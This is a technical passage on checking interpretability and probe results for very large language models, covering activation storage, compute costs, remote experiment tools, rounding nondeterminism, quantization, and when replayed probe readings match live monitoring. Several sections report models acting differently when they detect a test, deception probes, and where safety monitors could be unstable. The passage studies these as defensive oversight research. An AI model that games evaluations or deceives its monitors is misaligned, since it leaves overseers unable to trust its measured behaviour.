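An activation with 7,168 numbers at 2 bytes each takes up about 14 KB. Suppose a study uses 2,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, or 2 million tokens, and the model has 60 layers.

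| What the team saves | Size |
|---|---|
| Last token of each text, one layer | 29 MB |
| Last token of each text, sixty layers | 1.7 GB |
| Every token, one layer | 29 GB |
| Every token, sixty layers | 1.7 TB |

The first three files are easy to share, but the fourth is not. For a probe that reads one token per text, the second option is clearly the best, because it lets a checker try every layer with less than 2 GB of data. If a team saved only one layer, a checker couldn't find out whether the reported layer was a lucky choice. For probes that average over tokens, a team could save every token at a few layers, or every layer for a random sample of texts.

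Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more data than training a probe. To train one, Goodfire saved activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. Compression reduced the files by less than a quarter, to about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. Few outsiders could download that much, so in such cases it would be more practical to release the trained autoencoder with a small sample of activations to test it on.

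Li and colleagues showed that a trained model can recover much of a text from that text's activations, so activations of private texts need as much protection as the texts themselves.

### The cost of running and fitting

The computing resources needed to work with a very large model depend mostly on what the researcher wants to calculate. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, and the GPUs in the table differ in speed.

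| Job | Model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Save one token from each of 4,800 prompts, all layers | Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 |
| Score 371 dialogues with three lie detectors | Kimi K2.5 | 1.2 |
| Save one layer for 3 billion tokens | Kimi K2 Thinking | 480 |
| Fit a Jacobian lens on 250 passages | Inkling | 298 |
| Fit a Jacobian lens on 14 passages | Kimi K3 | 592 |

Scoring the 371 dialogues took less than five minutes on 16 GPUs, so the main obstacle to a check like this is getting access to 16 powerful GPUs at the same time.

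Fitting a Jacobian lens takes a lot of computation because it needs derivatives. One backward pass through the model gives the derivatives of a single number in the final residual stream with respect to the activations at all earlier layers. A model whose activations have 7,168 numbers therefore needs 7,168 backward passes for each passage of text, whereas saving activations takes one forward pass.

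Fireworks AI reports about 5.25 hours per passage for Kimi K3 on a machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, the 1,000 passages that Gurnee and colleagues used would take 42,000 GPU-hours. The long running time probably explains why the sample has only 14 passages. Fireworks AI gives the length of only one passage, which has 39 tokens. If the others are similar, the whole sample has about 550 tokens. That is less than half of the smallest sample that gave Gurnee and colleagues a consistently better lens than the alternatives, which is another reason for caution about the word lists found on Kimi.

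The other large lens, *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, is for a model with about 950 billion parameters from the company Thinking Machines. Fitting the lens took 18.6 hours on two machines with eight GPUs each, or about 1.2 GPU-hours per passage, compared with 42 for Kimi. The number of derivatives explains little of this difference, because Inkling's activations are only slightly smaller than Kimi's (6,144 numbers). Software may explain more, since the Inkling fit computed 64 derivatives at a time and used a version of the model compressed to 4-bit weights.

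The finished lens is small enough to share. Each layer has a 6,144 × 6,144 matrix of about 151 MB, so all 65 layers take up just under 10 GB. Anyone with stored activations from Inkling can use the lens without repeating the fit. The release also includes two half-lenses, each fitted on 125 of the passages. Their typical similarity is 0.997, where 1 means identical apart from rotation and scale, which suggests that more passages would change the lens very little. The comparison doesn't show whether a lens fitted on the compressed model also suits the uncompressed one.

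### What a checker cannot do with stored activations

A checker who has only a file of activations can fit new probes, shuffle the labels, add baselines and compare layers, but can't intervene on the model, because changing an activation at layer 20 has no visible effect until layers 21 onward have run. The checker can test whether truth is decodable from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. If a team releases the outputs of its steering experiments, including those for random directions, a checker can recompute the size of the effect but can't add an important control that the team left out.

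Researchers who cannot run the model also cannot test new prompts, although prompts such as negated statements and rewritten chat messages exposed many of the confounds found so far. A team can partly make up for this by asking critics for test prompts before it runs the batch job. An activation oracle is usually a copy of its target model, so an oracle for a trillion-parameter model is as hard to run as the model itself.

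Finally, the checker can't confirm that the activations came from the model named in the paper. The team may have committed fraud, used a compressed version by mistake, or not noticed that the developer had updated the weights. A hash doesn't help, because it shows only that the file hasn't changed since the team computed the hash.

### Spot checks

A checker who can borrow a large machine for an hour can re-extract a random sample. If a share f of the texts has wrong activations and the checker re-extracts k texts, the probability of finding at least one wrong text is about

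1 − (1 − f)^k

If an error affects 5% of the texts, checking 60 texts gives a 95% chance of catching it. If it affects 1%, the checker needs 300 texts for the same chance. An error that affects every text, such as using the wrong version of the model, shows up in the first text checked. The team should publish the hash of the full file before the checker chooses the sample, so that nobody can correct only the sampled texts afterwards.

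Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on one eight-GPU machine, so 60 texts of 1,000 tokens would take about four seconds once the model had loaded. The checker has to decide in advance how large a difference between runs to accept, because two correct runs on different hardware may not agree exactly.

A checker may need only a single GPU to test saved activations if the team has saved them for two neighboring layers at every token. The checker loads only the weights that compute the upper layer's activations from the lower layer's, runs them on the saved lower activations and compares the result with the saved upper ones. If a trillion parameters are spread evenly over sixty layers, one layer takes up about 33 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. This works for a standard transformer, where each layer's output depends only on the output of the previous layer. The checker can also re-extract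 all the activations by starting from the token vectors and running every layer in turn, which takes little memory but a lot of loading.

### Running experiments on a shared model

Remote access goes further than spot checks because it allows interventions and new prompts. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools for this. NNsight is a Python library for writing experiments on a model's internals, and NDIF is a service that keeps large open models loaded and runs many users' experiments on them.

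Suppose a researcher wants to set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to a fixed value and see how the model continues "The truth is the". With NNsight, this takes about ten lines of code. Before executing them, the library turns them into an "intervention graph", a list of operations in which getters read values from the model and setters write values back. The researcher's computer sends this small file to NDIF. The service carries out the operations while the model runs, which in this example produces the next word "lie", and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

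An operation can't use a value from a later layer to change an earlier layer in the same run, because the model has already computed the earlier layer. Otherwise, researchers can do almost anything they could do with the model on their own machine, including computing gradients. The intervention graph is also a useful artifact because it records exactly which values an experiment read and changed, and another researcher can run it again without rebuilding the original team's setup.

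A shared service needs fewer GPUs in total because it loads the weights once for everyone. On an ordinary computing cluster, each researcher must reserve GPUs and load the model separately. Researchers checking a result still depend on the host to offer the model they need, and they must trust it to run the version it names.

A checker with access to a cluster can use vLLM-Lens, a free add-on to vLLM, a program for serving large models. The add-on can save activations, apply probes and steer while the model writes. In its developers' benchmark, it was about eight times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library on a single GPU and about 20% slower than vLLM alone. It supports models spread over several machines, and its tests included the 371 dialogues on Kimi K2.5. It works only with the residual stream, which is enough for most probes and for steering but not for experiments on attention.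 Goodfire built its steering on the code for saving activations and used it to change Kimi K2 Thinking's written reasoning as the model produced it.

### When a small model can't stand in

Many researchers avoid the problem by studying a smaller model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open model each one used. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that score below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The survey dates from when Llama 3.1 405B was the best open model, so the share has probably changed, but the reasons for choosing small models remain.

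A small model is enough to support some claims. For instance, one example in an 8-billion-parameter model proves that a type of probe can confuse truth with the probability of the text. But a small model doesn't help if it doesn't show the behavior being studied. In 2026, researchers found signs of evaluation gaming (behaving differently because a prompt looks like a test) in GLM-5, a model with about 750 billion parameters. They also found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion, but not in smaller models. A model that is never aware of being tested can't provide the examples needed to build a probe for evaluation awareness.

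Size may not be the only reason a small model seems unaware that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios where an AI agent is tempted to misbehave, and found that most almost never mentioned being tested. Awareness also depended on how plausible the task was, and it disappeared even in capable models when the system prompt no longer told them to reflect on their own thinking. A small model that seems unaware might therefore show awareness with different prompts. Before attributing a difference to size, a researcher should run the large and the small model on the same prompts.

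Another option is to train the behavior into a model that lacks it, as Donnelly and colleagues did with the § sign. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained on documents saying that it uses type hints, an optional feature of Python, when someone is testing it but not in ordinary use. Steering then made the model act during tests as it would in ordinary use. Because the training determines how the model should behave in each case, the researchers can tell whether steering worked. But this training may create a simpler internal representation than the one that develops by itself in a larger model, so a method that works on the trained model could fail on the larger one.

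### Claims about closed models

Many of the most important claims concern models whose weights are private. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarizes one such claim from Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the assessment, the model became more aware of evaluations in the later stages of training, and sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations became active more often. Steering along such feature directions made the model mention less often that it was being tested.

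Outsiders can't refit these probes or re-extract the activations, so they can only apply the method to another model. The experiment with type hints did this, and others have tried the same kind of steering on GLM-5. A success shows that the method can work outside Anthropic, which makes the original claim more believable. But no result on another model shows whether Anthropic measured Sonnet 4.5 correctly.

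The best open models are not far behind closed models in ability. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Such models can therefore probably do the tasks that repeating a study requires. But models with similar test scores can differ internally because their developers used different data and training methods.

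Outside evaluators sometimes get early access to a closed model, but not necessarily to its activations. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, received an early version on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26. Apollo found so many remarks about being tested in the model's outputs that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The report also describes Anthropic's experiments on suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no access to the internals. If so, Apollo could not try suppressing these representations, which might have solved its problem.

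Developers have a commercial reason to keep weights private, since a competitor with the weights could offer the same model without paying to train it. They also have a safety reason, because people who run an open model on their own machines can retrain it to drop its safeguards. The safety argument is weaker for an older closed model once an open model matches it. In CAISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 is about as capable in cybersecurity as the closed model Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

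Neither reason applies fully to the other artifacts. Activations do reveal something about the weights. For example, the model's token scores are a fixed matrix times the final activation, so anyone with enough pairs of scores and activations could solve for the matrix. A list of the probe score and label for each test item reveals far less, and outsiders could use it to recompute the published statistics. If the developer also released the prompts, outsiders could train text-only baselines.

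A developer could also run the probe on new prompts from outsiders and return only the scores. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' intervention graphs could serve as the format for such requests. They cite a 2023 proposal by Bucknall and Trager for access that lets researchers see more of a model than ordinary commercial services do. Outsiders could then test a probe for a closed model on texts that its developer had never seen, though they would have to trust the developer to run the right model and return the real scores.

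## Whether a replayed reading matches a live one

Offline scoring assumes that a model computes the same activations for a text whether it generates the text or only processes it as input. This is true in exact arithmetic, but in practice a replay can differ from the live run in rounding, weight precision and the text itself.

### The order of addition

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. The number formats used in practice keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives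 an example of eight numbers that sum to exactly zero. Adding them in different orders produced 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

A single activation depends on many sums of this kind, each with thousands of terms. A GPU computes them with kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. When the GPU processes many texts together, the kernel can assign whole sums to every core. With only a few texts, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial sums at the end. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows attention code in which the number of parts depends partly on the batch size, the number of texts processed together. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations each time.

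Thinking Machines argues that differences between runs of a language model rarely come from cores finishing in an unpredictable order, although many people blame this. Its reason is that the models' kernels normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave the same result to the last bit.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this on whole models. Repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as five things stayed the same:

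- the type of GPU
- the software versions
- the number format of the weights and the kernel that reads them
- the number of GPUs sharing the work within each layer
- the batch size

The results did not depend on which individual card ran the computation or on the content of the other texts in the batch. But a major update of the kernel library changed hidden states by 1% to 5% of their length. Repeated runs gave different results only with a kernel for some compressed models, which added numbers in whatever order the cores finished.

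A checker with the same type of GPU can therefore reproduce an activation file exactly and compare it with the published hash, if the team has recorded its software versions and the batch size of every pass. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several GPU types on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a 4-billion-parameter model. The program could in principle replace the matching GPU, but it would probably be far too slow for a trillion-parameter model.

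### One probe, many configurations

Most checkers will not have an exact match, so they need to know how much rounding affects a probe. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with probes meant to distinguish positive from negative film reviews, or spam from ordinary text messages. Khatri ran each model with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in three number formats: 32-bit, float16 and bfloat16. (The last two both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision.) The activations came from four layers, at the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

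Khatri trained 768 probes, each on activations from one configuration, and tested them on activations from the others. At the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons, and in 74% of them it did not change at all. At the generated tokens, accuracy changed in 74% of comparisons, by up to 2.35 points.

Many of the changes don't affect accuracy because they cancel out. If 14 verdicts in 1,000 go from right to wrong and another 14 go from wrong to right, 28 verdicts have changed but accuracy is the same. Khatri therefore also compared the verdicts text by text, using probes on the final layer. The table separates texts where the two runs generated the same tokens at the recorded positions from texts where they did not.

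| Token the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all texts | Same tokens | Different tokens | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At the 20th token, about 96% of the changed verdicts come from texts where the two runs had generated different words. Rounding rarely changes a verdict directly, but it can change which token the model picks, and from then on the two runs are processing different texts.

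The model's choice of token changes more easily than the probe's verdict because the model chooses among more than 100,000 candidates, and the top two are often nearly tied. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered 0.14% of the probe verdicts at the prompt but 2.1% of the first generated tokens. By the 20th token, the runs had diverged for 25% of the texts, compared with 3.6% in float16, which rounds about eight times more finely. In 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered none of the tokens and none of the 201,960 verdicts.

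These replies were very short. If 25% of texts diverge within 20 tokens and the risk is the same at every token, that risk is about 1.4% per token, and 94% of replies would diverge within 200 tokens. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, 2026) reports consistent results from comparing bfloat16 with float16 on six models. Between 49% and 100% of prompts got different replies, depending on the model and benchmark, even though the models always picked the most probable token. Rerunning a model is therefore a poor way to recover the text of a long reply, so the team has to save the tokens.

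Khatri concludes that the probe is robust but its input is not, which is fair as a statement about rounding. But the 12.87% also reflects how much the probe depends on nearby words, because a probe that detected only the review's sentiment would give the same verdict whatever the model wrote next. The labels describe the prompt, which is identical in both runs, so whenever two verdicts differ, one is wrong. With a deception probe, two different verdicts could both be correct, because the model may have lied in only one run.

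The tests were also fairly easy for a probe. Most texts in Khatri's two tasks were far from the decision boundary, the batches were small, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. A safety probe on harder data will have more borderline cases. In these tests, AUROC changed by only 0.05 points at most, and with a threshold set for 1% false alarms, the detection rate changed by at most 0.34 points.

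Rounding error can grow quickly with depth while hardly growing relative to the length of the activation, because activations usually get longer in deeper layers. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, found that the squared error in Qwen3-14B grows exponentially from layer to layer. They trace most of it to kernels adding in 32 bits and then rounding the result to 16 bits for the next kernel. Khatri divided the error by the length of the activation and found that this relative error was typically only 1.6 times as large in deeper layers as in an early one. The relative error matters more for a probe that rescales its inputs, as Khatri's did.

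One configuration, Gemma in float16, produced no usable data. The activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold, and 80% of the stored files contained invalid values. This problem is easy to detect by checking the files for invalid values.

### Making the live run repeatable

A developer can remove the effect of batch size by using kernels that always add in the same order. According to Cankaya, an early set of such kernels reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own. Computing everything in 32 bits also works, but Zhu and colleagues report a slowdown of 4.2 to 13.1 times. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that controlling every addition is unnecessary, since a small error changes the text only if it changes which token is chosen.

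Khatri suggests a less demanding option for monitors. After the model has written a reply, the developer runs the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration and applies the probe to that pass. The official reading is then a replay, which an outsider can repeat exactly. This doesn't work for a monitor that has to interrupt the model mid-reply.

### Quantized weights

Many people who cannot fit a large model on their hardware run a quantized version, which uses 8, 4 or even 2 bits per weight instead of 16. Cankaya ranks number format and quantization as the largest source of numerical differences between runs, ahead of GPU type and batch size.

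Quantization also introduces a different kind of error. Let W be a layer's weight matrix, E the error from quantizing it and x the layer's input. The output is then

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

The quantization error in the weights, E, is the same for every text. If the inputs have something in common, as they usually do, Ex will push all activations partly in the same direction and so may shift all of a probe's scores by a similar amount. A uniform shift leaves the AUROC unchanged but can move scores across the threshold, so a good AUROC on a quantized model is weak evidence that the old threshold still works.

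The direct test would be to fit a probe on the full-precision model, apply it unchanged to the quantized one and compare the scores text by text. Most of the published evidence comes from other tests. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) found that truth can still be decoded from the activations of models with 4-bit and 2-bit weights. But they fitted new probes to the quantized models, so the result shows that the information survives, not that it stays along the same direction. The models' own judgments of simple statements suggest that 4-bit quantization is much safer than 2-bit. Llama-3.1-8B correctly judged about 97% of affirmative statements at 16 bits and about 95% to 97% at 4 bits, depending on the quantization method. Two 2-bit versions scored 85% and 68%.

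Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared individual neurons at 4 and 8 bits. The number of neurons that are almost always inactive stayed about the same. Other effects varied by model, but none were drastic. This is mildly reassuring, but a probe's direction combines thousands of numbers and could still shift.

There is even less evidence on lenses. solarkyle released readings from 4-bit models as a check that a Jacobian lens still works after quantization. Others could use them to measure how often the top-ranked tokens match those at full precision.

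In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026), quantizing search models' weights to 4 bits changed the top result in 20% to 30% of cases. With 8-bit activations as well, the top result changed in 56% to 60% of cases, but the models' classifications changed in only 7% to 9%. The top result changed more often when the candidates were closer together. A readout that picks the best of many options, such as a lens's top token, is probably more vulnerable than a two-class probe.

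### Who wrote the text

Teacher forcing feeds the same tokens to both runs. Zhu and colleagues and Cankaya used it to avoid comparing activations from different sentences. But *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that each prediction then depends on the supplied answer, not on what the model would have written before it. If the model would have got the third word wrong, it is still given the correct third word when it predicts the fourth.

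The supplied text can also produce results that a researcher credits to something else. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) describes this problem in systems that translate brain recordings into sentences. Several produce useful text only if they receive the correct previous word at every step. An independent analysis found that some of them did about as well when random noise replaced the recording, so their language model must have been predicting each word from the supplied ones. A deception probe can have a similar advantage on a replayed reply. Halfway through a lie, the input already includes the first half, so the probe may be reacting to that text rather than to an intention to deceive.

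What a replay can show therefore depends on where the text came from.

When the model's own reply is replayed with everything that preceded it, the activations match those of the live run, apart from rounding, so the replayed reading can safely be used in place of a live one.

Replaying a model's own reply without the original system prompt or hidden reasoning, or with a different chat template, gives the model a different input, and no numerical tolerance can make up for that. Such mistakes can be impossible to rule out later. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a planned comparison between a new run and an archived one for which there was no record of the tokenizer, chat template, stop tokens or exact model version. The paper recommends saving these, along with the software versions and a checksum of the model.

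Using a reply that someone else wrote is fine for a probe of what a text says, such as its topic or whether a statement is true. It is risky if the probe is supposed to read a choice the model makes, such as the decision to lie, to refuse or to do badly on a test on purpose. When researchers insert a wrong answer, the model has not decided to give one. It might represent the answer as somebody's mistake, and a probe fitted to such examples could learn to detect mistakes instead of deliberate failure.

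A probe trained on text the model didn't write can still be useful. The deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues was trained on sentences that researchers had inserted, and it ranked Llama's own deceptive replies very well. But that result covers only a few kinds of deception in one model. To find out whether authorship matters for another behavior, a researcher can collect replies to the same prompts from the model itself and from another source, fit a probe to each set, and test both probes on both sets. If the probe fitted to the other source's replies does clearly worse on the model's replies than the probe fitted to the model's own, its score on text from the other source doesn't show how well it will work in live use.

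A checker can also test whether a model wrote a transcript that a team attributes to it. Teacher forcing gives the model's most probable token at every position without extra computation. If the model originally generated the most probable token each time, nearly all the tokens in the transcript should match these, except a few where two candidates were almost tied. Text by another author will contain many more mismatches. If the model sampled its tokens at random, the checker has to compare their probabilities with those of fresh samples instead.

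### Choosing among near ties

A readout can give almost the same scores in a replay and a live run and still lead to different decisions. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) reports this for models that answer questions about video. A model asked which object a person will pick up can guess before the hand reaches anything, but it should wait for the evidence. A probe on the model's activations scores whether the frames shown so far contain that evidence. The system looks at a series of overlapping clips, called checkpoints, and gives the answer from the one with the highest probe score.

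Nearly all their results come from replays, in which they computed the score and answer at every checkpoint and then applied the selection rule. As a check, they ran the system live on 64 questions. Live and replayed accuracy differed by 0.031, or two questions, but the live run and the replay chose the same checkpoint for only 44% of the questions.

Each question had about 27 checkpoints, many with nearly equal scores. When Ben-Ami and colleagues repeated the same computation on the same frames, the stored and new activations had a cosine similarity of 0.99997. The small difference still changed the chosen checkpoint about a quarter of the time. Accuracy didn't change in this test, presumably because clips with similar scores often lead to the same answer.

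Ben-Ami and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the closeness of the scores, not to a fault in the replay. That can only be part of the explanation, because repeating the computation left about 75% of the choices unchanged, well above the 44% agreement between replay and live runs. The live run probably differed in some other way too, perhaps in how it decoded the video. The match in accuracy is also weak evidence, because with 64 questions a real gap of several points could easily go unnoticed. They say that the check does not establish that replay and live runs are equivalent, and that nobody should use their experiments to predict which checkpoint the system will choose.

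They found the same pattern across GPU types. Values for single items differed by up to 0.113, while averages agreed to within 0.0059. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026) makes the general point that stable scores do not guarantee stable decisions, because an item close to a threshold can cross it after a tiny change.

### Claims that need a live run

Averages are more stable than individual decisions because the changes partly cancel. Suppose a share f of the verdicts on n texts changes, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or to create one. The resulting change in accuracy has a standard deviation of

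√(f / n)

For 1,000 texts, the formula gives about 0.5 percentage points with Khatri's 2.76% at the 20th token and about 0.09 points with the 0.08% at the prompt. It does not account for errors that push all scores in the same direction, as quantization can.

| Claim | Is a replay enough? |
|---|---|
| The probe's AUROC on a fixed set of texts | Yes |
| One probe is more accurate than another on those texts | Yes, if the gap is larger than the noise |
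| The probe would have flagged this saved reply | Yes, unless the score is close to the threshold |
| The probe will flag the model's next reply to this prompt | No, because the reply may be different |
| The monitor would have stopped the agent at step 40 | Only with a live run, or if no score before or at step 40 is close to the threshold |
| Stopping the agent would have prevented the harm | No |

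The claim about step 40 is difficult because it depends on every verdict up to that point. Suppose a monitor checks an agent after each of 1,000 steps, and rounding changes 0.15% of its verdicts, as it did for Khatri's matching texts at the 20th token. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one verdict differs between two runs is 1 − 0.9985^1000, or about 78%. Such a change could move the first alarm, even though the two runs agree on almost every step.

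The last claim needs a live run even if the replay's arithmetic is perfect, because stored activations record what happened when nobody acted on the reading. A replay can evaluate a decision rule only if the decision does not affect later inputs. The video system meets this condition, since the next frames are the same whichever checkpoint it picks. An agent with access to a computer does not meet it. If a monitor blocks an action, the agent will see an error message and may try something else, and the stored activations don't show what it would try.

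### A tolerance test

A checker who reruns the model on a sample of texts needs a rule for deciding whether the new scores match the published ones. A fixed limit such as 0.01 would be arbitrary, because the normal amount of noise depends on the model, the number format and the probe. The checker can measure that noise first:

1. Draw 300 texts at random and feed the model exactly the saved tokens. Stop if any activation is invalid.
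2. Run them twice, changing everything that could legitimately differ from the original run, such as the batch size, the attention kernel and, if possible, the type of GPU.
3. Compute how far the probe's score for each text moves between these two runs. Take as the tolerance the value that 99% of the differences stay below.
4. Compare the published scores with those from one of the runs. About 3 of the 300 should differ by more than the tolerance. More than 8 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.
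5. Average the differences with their signs. The average should be close to zero compared with its own margin of error.
6. Look at the verdicts that changed. Apart from the few texts beyond the tolerance, they should all have scores within the tolerance of the threshold.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the alarm threshold is 2.0. A text that scored 2.03 in the published file and 1.99 in the rerun passes, even though its score fell below the threshold. The checker should list it as undecided, not as an alarm. A text that went from 2.6 to 1.9 needs an explanation. If every score dropped by 0.04, all the texts would pass the fourth step, but the fifth would reveal the common shift, and the checker should find out whether one of the runs used quantized weights or a different version of the model.

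The 1% in the fourth step is approximate because the tolerance is estimated from 300 texts. The test also assumes that the checker's two runs differ from each other about as much as the original run differed from either of them. If the checker can change only the batch size, the tolerance will be too strict, since hardware and attention kernels tend to have larger effects. A failure would then be a reason to look for the cause, but not yet evidence of an error. If the checker uses the same GPU type, software and batch size as the original team, the tolerance is zero and comparing hashes is enough.

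For claims about decisions, the checker should also run the whole system live on some items, count how often it makes the same choice as the replay, and compare that rate with how often two replays agree with each other. In the video study, that would mean comparing the 44% agreement between the live run and the replay with the roughly 75% agreement between repeated computations, then looking for whatever else differed in the live run.
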